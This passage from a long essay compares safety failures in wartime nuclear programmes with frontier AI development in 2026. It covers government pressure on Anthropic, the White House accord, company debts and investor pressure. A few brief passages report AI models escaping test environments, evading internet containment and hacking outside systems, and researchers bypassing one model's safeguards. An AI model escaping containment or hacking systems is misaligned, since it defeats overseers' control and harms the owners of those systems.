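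Mayak's managers took safety risks that Groves would not have needed to take. In early 1949, tubes inside the reactor corroded and began to leak. The Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a second load of fuel, so staff pulled out the radioactive slugs, many of them by hand, for reuse. Workers at the reactor and the chemical plant commonly received around 100 roentgens a year in this period, and doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand of them.

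From 1949 the plant also poured liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank and watered their animals. The authorities did not tell the roughly 28,000 people living along its banks what was in the water. They later banned people from using the river and moved thousands away, again without giving the real reason. Most of the radioactivity went into the river in 1950 and 1951, after the first bomb test had succeeded. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated a large area to the northeast, which Moscow did not publicly admit until 1989.

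All five wartime patterns appeared at Mayak without a declared war, so they do not depend on one. They may still depend on survival pressure, because Soviet leaders felt a great deal of it. They had lost more than 20 million people to a German invasion, and they now faced a rival that had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and was initially the only country to have them. By the time of the worst dumping, there was also a war in Korea.

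Dictatorship was also a cause. Soviet villagers could not sue, and no newspaper would have printed their story. New Mexico's ranchers could at least in theory go to court, which worried Groves enough that he got them an evacuation plan. Fear of lawsuits made the Army take precautions before the Trinity test, though it also kept the Army quiet afterwards. There was no such fear at Mayak, so the peacetime programme there did far more harm than Trinity. This suggests that a lack of legal and public checks matters at least as much as war does.

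### What these cases cannot settle

These examples include fewer independent cases than it appears. Daghlian and Slotin worked at the same laboratory, with the same piece of plutonium and the same inherited methods. The first Soviet bomb copied an American design obtained by spies, and its builders were racing to match the Americans. For most purposes, the examples amount to one American programme and the Soviet response to it.

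These cases are also famous because they went wrong. Failures can show that urgency was present when people got hurt, but forecasting requires knowing how often people get hurt under urgency. That means also counting the times hurried people were careful, and the Manhattan Project had many. Its theorists checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, DuPont's engineers built reserve capacity into the Hanford reactors, and the Trinity planners held a full rehearsal. Wartime torpedoes and bombers, which factories built by the thousand, offer a larger sample than atomic bombs.

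A comparison with unhurried programmes is also missing. The American tests in Nevada from 1951 had a permanent site, years of earlier measurements and trained monitors. They still dropped fallout on people in Nevada and Utah whom officials had told there was no danger. If haste were the main reason for the silence at Trinity, officials should have been much more candid about the later tests. The Nevada tests suggest that secrecy and fear of liability can stop officials from being candid even without a deadline.

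In New Mexico, military command and ignorance of radiation affected safety along with haste and secrecy. The Soviet programme had the same four conditions without a declared war, but it also operated in a police state. None of these cases shows what investor pressure would have done.

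## Laws, orders and contracts: private firms and the absence of a declared war

The Army commanded the Manhattan Project, but private companies built and ran most of its plants. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford and operated them until 1946, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge. Private firms employed engineers in both cases, so the first disanalogy, that private firms decide about AI while governments decided about the bomb, depends on what the contracts and the law left firms and governments free to decide.

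### DuPont's dollar

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuPont was still reluctant to take the job in November 1942, when Groves told its leaders that the project was essential to the country's defence and could affect the outcome of the war. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager who later became its president, remembered that the work then became "a question of patriotic duty".

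DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no profit and no patent rights, according to a passage from Groves's memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*. Many wartime contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee as profit, but DuPont's fee was one dollar, included only for legal reasons. Carpenter had a reputation to protect, since critics of the First World War had called DuPont and other munitions makers merchants of death. *Time* later reported that the company waited years for its dollar because the government was slow to terminate the contract. DuPont then agreed to the same terms for a plant to make materials for the hydrogen bomb.

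The government also assumed all responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work, as Vannevar Bush explained in a letter he sent to Roosevelt at DuPont's request. Roosevelt initialled the letter, and DuPont kept a copy. The planners had in mind the women who had painted watch dials with radium around the time of the First World War and fallen ill years later. A private company could hardly insure itself against illnesses that might appear decades after the work ended.

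DuPont therefore had no profit to gain by finishing early and little money to lose in an accident. Its engineers were careful anyway, and their caution rescued the first reactor. The Chicago physicists who designed it wanted about 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel running through a block of graphite. DuPont's engineers knew that chemical plants often develop problems when scaled up, so they insisted on adding tubes in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004. Some of the physicists thought this was a waste of time.

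The reactor started up in late September 1944, ran for some hours, then lost power and shut down. The next day it did the same. The physicists worked out that it was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well and has a half-life of about nine hours. A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission leads, on average, to at least one more, and the xenon was pulling that average below one. More fuel would raise it again, and because of DuPont the reactor had 504 spare tubes to hold the fuel. This avoided a redesign that would have taken months, and the reactor reached full power early in 1945.

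The spare tubes protected production, though, and protected people only incidentally. Hanford's workers had to leave used fuel under water before dissolving it, so that its radioactive iodine could decay. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so 32 extra days of waiting leave a sixteenth of it. In 1945 the Army wanted plutonium sooner, and DuPont's engineers, who had been free to add a third more tubes to a reactor, had much less say over a delivery date. The plant shortened the wait, and more iodine went up the stacks and drifted over farms. The people living there learned about the releases in 1986.

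DuPont and a frontier AI company differ mainly in who sets the pace, who is liable and who can stop the work. At Hanford, the Army set the pace, the government was liable, and Groves or the president could have stopped the whole project. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own release dates and pay for the harm they cause if they lose in court, and each can stop only its own work.

Liability differs less between the wartime and AI cases than it appears to. Suppose a company worth *W* runs a risk *p* of causing harm worth *H*. If *H* is larger than *W*, the company's expected loss is at most *pW*, because it cannot pay out more than it has, and other people bear the rest. DuPont had a letter from the president protecting it from liability. Limited liability and bankruptcy law give an AI company's owners similar protection when the harm is very large, but not when it is small.

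### What wartime law allowed

Within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let government agencies sign contracts without competitive bidding and let censors read mail and cables leaving the country. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 gave the president wide power to ration materials, inspect companies' books, and take land before settling the price. Companies that ignored the rationing rules risked prosecution. The government ended the production of civilian cars and closed most gold mines. In 1944, when the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward defied an order in a labour dispute, two soldiers carried him out of his office in his chair.

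The Manhattan Project used these powers heavily. Within days of taking over in September 1942, Groves had the right to the highest priority rating, which put his orders for scarce materials ahead of nearly everyone else's. In early 1943 officials told about 1,500 people in and around Hanford that the government had acquired their land under its war powers. According to the National Park Service, the landowners received small settlements and had 30 to 90 days to leave, and the Army shut out the tribes who used the area. Some landowners went to court and won higher prices, though they could not argue that the plant was dangerous, because nobody would tell them what it was for.

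Much wartime control was formally voluntary. The press followed a code that the Office of Censorship had no power to enforce, and nearly all editors complied when the office asked them in June 1943 to print nothing about atom smashing. DuPont also agreed to a government request. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government at war with compulsory powers in reserve, so the word "voluntary" in an official document is little evidence of how free people were to refuse unless someone did.

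### Orders written as if in wartime

In an executive order on 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, use it to train AI models for research, and try to show a first working version within 270 days. Companies can take part as partners, but the order does not set when they must finish a model or how long they must test it.

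Hegseth went further in his AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department issued the strategy on 9 January as a six-page memorandum to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). His remark about slowness and imperfect alignment comes under the heading "Speed Wins", and he did not define alignment. The rest of that paragraph is about how quickly the department adopts new systems, so he may have meant agreement between offices rather than AI with the wrong goals. On either reading, he put speed ahead of something that would normally cause a delay.

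He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He asked for monthly figures on how quickly projects were deployed. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

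Hegseth's board puts the Pentagon's testers in much the same position as the health group at Trinity, because their objections now hold only until somebody waives them. But Groves answered to hardly anyone outside the project, while the board cannot waive a test that Congress has written into law. The memorandum is also public, so anyone can read it and object.

The memorandum covers the military's use of AI and leaves companies to decide what to train and when to release it. The 30 days begin when a company puts a model on sale, so the rule limits the time for the Pentagon's checks, not the developer's. The memorandum affects developers through their contracts. Hegseth wanted models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and he gave his officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

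### The threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to drop those limits. Hegseth said he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* cites experts who thought such a use of the law would be unprecedented.

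Congress passed that Act in 1950 for the Korean War, which it never declared. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, quotes an original definition of national defence that mostly covered military and atomic energy production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have since stretched the definition to subsidise industries they favour. For 76 years the Act has let presidents direct private industry without a declaration of war, but it needs regular renewal, and the extension in force in February ran only through September 2026.

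In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) sets out what Hegseth could have demanded, dividing the Act's main power in two. First, the government can make a company fill defence orders before any others. Agencies do this regularly, and it is the power behind the top-priority rating that the U.S.-China commission wanted for AI. Second, the government can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. It used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have barely used it since, and courts have hardly tested it.

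Much then depends on whether the government is asking for a product that already exists. If Hegseth wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, he could argue that only the terms of sale would change, and the law's broad wording on conditions would help him. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such service, and that the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, thinks the wording slightly favours the government here. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would be much harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product and might violate the company's freedom of speech if training a model counts as an editorial choice.

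He also saw that Hegseth had no need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic refused, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to Lawfare, and chosen a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, together with a government-wide ban. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and forbade other contractors to use it as a subcontractor, and Anthropic sued. DuPont had also hesitated, but it gave in after an appeal to patriotism and faced no such punishment.

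A federal judge in California ruled that the designation of Anthropic was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. In a separate case under another law, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused because it would not manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the same court upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting, and in October Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

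The April ruling weakens the second disanalogy, the absence of a declared war. Congress has not declared war since 1942, yet judges treated a military conflict as a reason to defer to the Pentagon in a dispute about an AI company's contract. Hegseth's wartime pressure on Anthropic was for fewer restrictions on a finished product. He did not ask the company to build the next one faster or test it less.

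### The government as a brake

Four months after the ultimatum, the administration restricted access to AI models on national security grounds. On 12 June, according to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. That evening the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's staff, and the company said it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

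Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that the order might have brought the pause in AI development that safety experts had long wanted, though from an unlikely source, unless it was revenge for the quarrel with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the end of the short-lived restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department worked with the company on the model's "alignment" with American interests.

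Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a White House request that OpenAI initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government used no emergency power, but it had cut off a competitor's model two weeks earlier.

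These interventions were in addition to an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow up to 30 days for government access before a release and to prepare for classified tests. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly rules out any licence or permit for AI models. Semafor calls the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems right given what happened to Fable 5.

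Thirty days is a long time in an industry that revises its products every few months, so this review could slow releases more than any company's promise would. But its terms are secret, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from AI policy advocates, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of ways to misuse a model would help people misuse it. But secrecy also narrows review, as it did in the war, because outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what it does when a model fails.

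### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls, for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

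1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they report.

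The Trinity test had very little independent safety oversight, because its safety staff answered to the man who ran it. Under the accord, the people who check the controls can report to the board, and at least one of them comes from outside the company. A company that follows these terms in good faith should find it harder to ignore its own safety staff.

The signatories face no penalty if they do not comply with the accord. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for later laws or regulations but creates none. It does not limit how fast a company can train its next model, and no reported term requires the company to delay a release until the auditor is satisfied. Because all six accept the same audits, none should fall behind another by paying for them, but the effect on the pace of the race depends on assumptions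 set out in mathematical models.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies that signed the accord already followed several of its practices and that these sometimes fail. In one case, an OpenAI model got around a mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with a duty to hear such warnings might have made a difference, but it might also have agreed with the executives.

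Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, as if the job were done. Sacks's view has some merit because a public promise can acquire legal force that the companies making it did not give it. American regulators can sue a company that deceives customers about its practices, and shareholders can sue one that misleads them. Such lawsuits would punish a company for lying about its audits, but not for racing its competitors.

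Trump also said he was considering a ten-person safety committee. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI more as a security matter than a consumer one. A president can create a task force alone, but the task force can use only the powers Congress has already given the president and the agencies, so creating one does not by itself change what the government can make a company do.

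### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union has the clearest legal power over frontier AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

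That would hurt, but a company that expects to gain more by launching first could treat it as a cost of doing business. Exclusion from the European market is a bigger threat. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers don't cover accidents that happen before a model goes on sale.

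Many Chinese AI developers are private companies too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is an online retailer with shareholders around the world. But the Chinese government has more control over them than the US government has over OpenAI. Companies need its approval before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and reviewers check political content closely. A 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. In November 2020, soon after the founder of the payments company Ant Group criticised regulators in a speech, they stopped the company from listing its shares, two days before trading was due to start.

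Beijing could probably slow its companies more easily than any Western government could, but it has shown more interest in controlling what they publish and helping them catch up than in slowing them down. Chinese companies also compete hard on price and choose what to build, so the comparison with Beria's programme at Mayak is poor even in China.

### Who can object and who can stop everyone

In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. They sent it through Army channels, but it never reached Truman, and the government kept it secret for years.

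Critics of AI policy can object more openly than wartime critics could. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support. Journalists found out about the warnings inside OpenAI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took a complaint about another company's model to the White House and got action the same day, although Amazon is not a typical competitor because it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Wartime patterns that depended on keeping people quiet should therefore be weaker in AI, at least where outsiders know there is something to object to.

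The language of war could erode some of this. Hegseth used it to loosen the Pentagon's own testing rules, and the judges in Washington gave weight to a real conflict. But officials also cited national security when they took Fable 5 off the market. Talk of danger from abroad gives officials more room to act, and within a single year they have used that room both to speed AI up and to restrain it. DuPont's managers faced much steadier pressure from an Army that wanted plutonium as soon as possible.

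All these checks work on one company, or one decision, at a time. Groves could have slowed the entire American bomb programme with an order, and no other country was close to finishing a bomb. Nobody has that power over AI. Trump held back two of Anthropic's models for 18 days while other companies kept selling theirs. The European Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot stop an American company from training the next one at home. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. Amodei has proposed legislation to cover all the frontier companies in the United States, but even if Congress passed it, Chinese developers could continue.

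## Company accounts and studies of other industries: what investor pressure does to safety

How much a frontier AI company loses by delaying alone depends on what it owes, which outsiders mostly had to guess until recently. Then Anthropic decided to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, and it had to publish its accounts first.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent in the previous quarter. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's filing of 2 November. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had to buy on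 short contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also set aside $2 billion to match its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, it would have made a profit.

Anthropic's IPO filing lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing power and data centres. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

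Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

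Anthropic could get out of some of its computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) uses an unofficial ledger that lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can leave even its non-cancelable deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, but it cannot leave them simply by deciding to train its next model more slowly.

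OpenAI has not published a filing of this kind, so its figures come from investors and leaked documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Aggressive price cuts helped it grow by almost half in three months. In February OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

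The companies that build the data centres borrow heavily. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, officials called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place was increasingly likely to spread. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is an example of circular financing, because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers and some of the money it invests can come back as payment for the use of its computers.

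### How a delay becomes a threat

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and its safety staff ask for another month of testing. The company has already ordered computers to run the model, and it has to pay for many of them whether or not anyone uses them. During the delay, Anthropic would lose the extra income from the new model and save very little. A firm that rented its computers by the hour could return them for the month and stop paying for them.

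Some customers would then try a rival's newer model and, without long contracts, some would stay with it. Revenue would fall short of what shareholders expected. Lenders and suppliers would want better terms for the next data centre, or would sell the space to someone else. With fewer computers, the company would probably finish its following model late as well, and this is the dangerous step because the disadvantage from a single delay would become permanent.

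The cost of the first month of delay depends mostly on how fast the company is growing. If a delay pushes all future revenue back by one month, the revenue lost over the following year equals monthly revenue at the end of the year minus monthly revenue at the start. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would take in $26.5 billion a month a year later, and the delay would cost about $21 billion. At 10 percent a quarter, the same delay would cost $2.6 billion. Both estimates are too high, because customers would keep buying more of the old model in the meantime, but they show why managers of a fast-growing company consider a month's delay so expensive.

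Even $21 billion would not ruin Anthropic. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its record share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together that is more than three times what falls due within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises these reserves in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calculating that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

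A long stall in revenue growth could exhaust the company's funds. The filing leaves about $825 billion to pay after the first year. Spread evenly over five years, that would be nearly $14 billion a month. If revenue stayed at $5.7 billion a month, the shortfall would be about $8 billion a month, and $228 billion would last a little over two years, not counting salaries. The real payments may be spread over a longer period, and suppliers might prefer renegotiating to bankrupting their biggest customer. But Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

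Anthropic can survive releasing a model late but not falling behind for good, and its managers can't tell in advance which delay will be the start of falling behind. OpenAI has less room for error, since it loses more money than Anthropic on less revenue, and its own July forecast had it burning through $278 billion in cash.

### Nobody held shares in the Manhattan Project

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks that finance sets AI apart from the bomb altogether. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) quotes his own *Financial Times* article, which contrasts bomb-makers who struggled with their consciences with an industry fuelled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He distrusts historical comparisons in general because people tend to choose ones with a comforting end, and he notes that they talk more about the Manhattan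 Project than about Hiroshima.

Tooze also cites an online post by Esteban Actis, who argues that the United States could have stopped the bomb project in 1942 without a noticeable effect on its economy. Stopping the AI boom in 2026, Actis argues, would make the economy collapse, so nobody has any incentive to slow down.

Actis is right about 1942. The Treasury paid for the bomb, DuPont took a fee of one dollar, and no pension fund held a stake in Hanford. Cancelling the project would have embarrassed the officials who had hidden its cost from Congress, but nobody would have lost their savings.

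Markets react strongly to news about AI companies' revenue. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, rather than the $70 billion previously circulated. The difference came largely from how the company counted sales through its cloud partners. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 8 percent that day, while Oracle's fell 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. The timing does not prove that the report caused the falls, but investors who sell over a difference in how revenue is counted would presumably also sell if a company paused development.

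Investor pressure affects governments as well as companies. During the war, officials pressed contractors to hurry. Officials who wanted AI companies to slow down would have to answer to voters with retirement savings in technology shares, and to economists who credit AI investment with supporting growth.

Actis's argument proves less about any particular safety decision, though, because he compares ending one whole programme with ending another. A manager at OpenAI decides whether to spend three more weeks on a test, not whether the AI boom continues. A company can evidently survive a short interruption. The government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, and five months later investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

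A crash would also slow AI down, because companies need to raise money to buy chips. Something similar happened after 2000, when telephone companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt and the digging stopped. Setbacks in a war tend to make a government spend more on weapons, whereas investor pressure can destroy the funding that keeps the AI race going. But a crash is a painful way to get a pause, and it can't be relied on to come when one is needed.

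### Weaker than survival pressure, or only different

People plainly stand to lose less under investor pressure than they did in wartime. If an AI company went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose only money, and its engineers would have job offers within the week. People in London in 1940 expected far worse from defeat.

But the effect of pressure on a decision also depends on how soon and how certainly a delay leads to a loss. Moving the Trinity test by two days would probably have made no difference to the war, whereas a chief executive who misses a sales target hears about it within weeks. Investor pressure also doesn't end, because a public company reports to shareholders every three months and each report is a new reason for urgency. The Manhattan Project remained urgent after the German threat had passed, but only because people found new reasons for it.

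Investors are easier to deal with than a wartime enemy because a company can talk to them. It can explain a delay, ask for patience, and show them that a disaster would cost more than the delay. Some will sell their shares anyway, but others may care a good deal about safety, if only because a company can't make money from a banned product.

Heavy debt can make the two kinds of pressure much more alike. A company that owes $100 billion might be worth $90 billion if it tests its product properly, in which case the lenders would take everything and the shareholders would get nothing. If it skips the tests, it might have an even chance of being worth $130 billion or $40 billion. The average is only $85 billion, so skipping the tests destroys value, but it gives the shareholders an even chance of getting $30 billion instead of nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Governments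 that are losing wars do it too, because once defeat looks certain they have little more to lose from a reckless gamble.

No frontier AI company appears to be in that position in December 2026. The market values Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars, so its shareholders would lose a lot if a disaster destroyed the company. On this reasoning, investor pressure is least dangerous while investors remain confident. It would become more dangerous after a fall in share prices, at companies still bound by commitments they had made before the fall.

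### Company structures that limit investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are expected to act for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose, which it repeats on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) treats this form as the first layer of the company's protection, with a trust on top.

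The trust is the more unusual part. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic described it as a body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and whose power over the board would grow with time. The trustees can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. In most other shareholder votes, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. The public can buy ordinary shares, but outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders in these votes, even together.

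Investors therefore have very little formal power over Anthropic, which makes the company a useful test of whether investor pressure works through votes. There are several reasons to think it mostly works in other ways.

If the trustees wanted a six-month delay, they could appoint directors who agreed, but the trustees cannot pay the bills, and the new directors would face the same $70 billion due within the year.

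Employees also have money at stake. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. But the employees include some of the people most worried about AI, so nobody can be sure how they would vote.

The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it, and outsiders find the duty to balance interests hard to enforce. Delaware lets shareholders sue directors who fail in that duty, provided they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A person harmed by a model has no such right unless they own that much stock.

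Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic has no plan to slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants everyone else to be bound by the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI before it follows them. It also told investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to do most of the work of improving AI. A trust may be able to stop shareholders from replacing cautious directors, but it can't stop those directors from believing, perhaps correctly, that caution would let a worse company take the market.

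OpenAI began as a charity and is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation in which the foundation held about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove directors. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California approved the change on the promise that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance the two.

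Under an earlier version of this structure, the charity's board had already failed to enforce a major decision. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with it. Investors had no vote, but within days nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to employ them, and the board took Altman back. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying together. The board had not dismissed Altman over a particular unsafe model, so the episode does not show how a safety dispute would end. But a board that cannot make a chief executive's dismissal last will hesitate before trying to stop a release.

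Advertising is a milder example of what a need for revenue can do. Altman once called the idea of advertisements in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a last resort. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began showing them in February 2026. A company with a charitable parent gave up a stated preference to bring in revenue, though showing advertisements is not a safety shortcut.

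Google and Meta have no public-benefit duty, but their founders hold most of the votes through special shares, so ordinary investors cannot overrule them either. The founders can use that control for whatever they want. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could delay a model for a year or release it tomorrow.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Nobody has yet measured how investor pressure affects safety at AI companies, because the companies are few and young, and most disclose little about their testing. Economists have measured this effect in other industries. American companies must keep records of serious workplace injuries, and analysts at banks and brokers publish earnings forecasts for each listed company, which provide a good measure of the pressure it faces.

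A company's share price can fall sharply when it misses an earnings forecast. eBay's fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent a share below the analysts' consensus. Managers therefore look for ways to make up small shortfalls, such as putting off spending or getting more work out of people before the reporting period ends.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts gets workers hurt. They matched company accounts with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. Their data covered 868 firms and 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace observed for one year). They compared firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably.

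Injury rates were between 5 and 15 percent higher at firms that just met earnings expectations. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a summary for lawyers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. With a 12 percent increase, a workplace with five injuries a year for every hundred workers would have 5.6.

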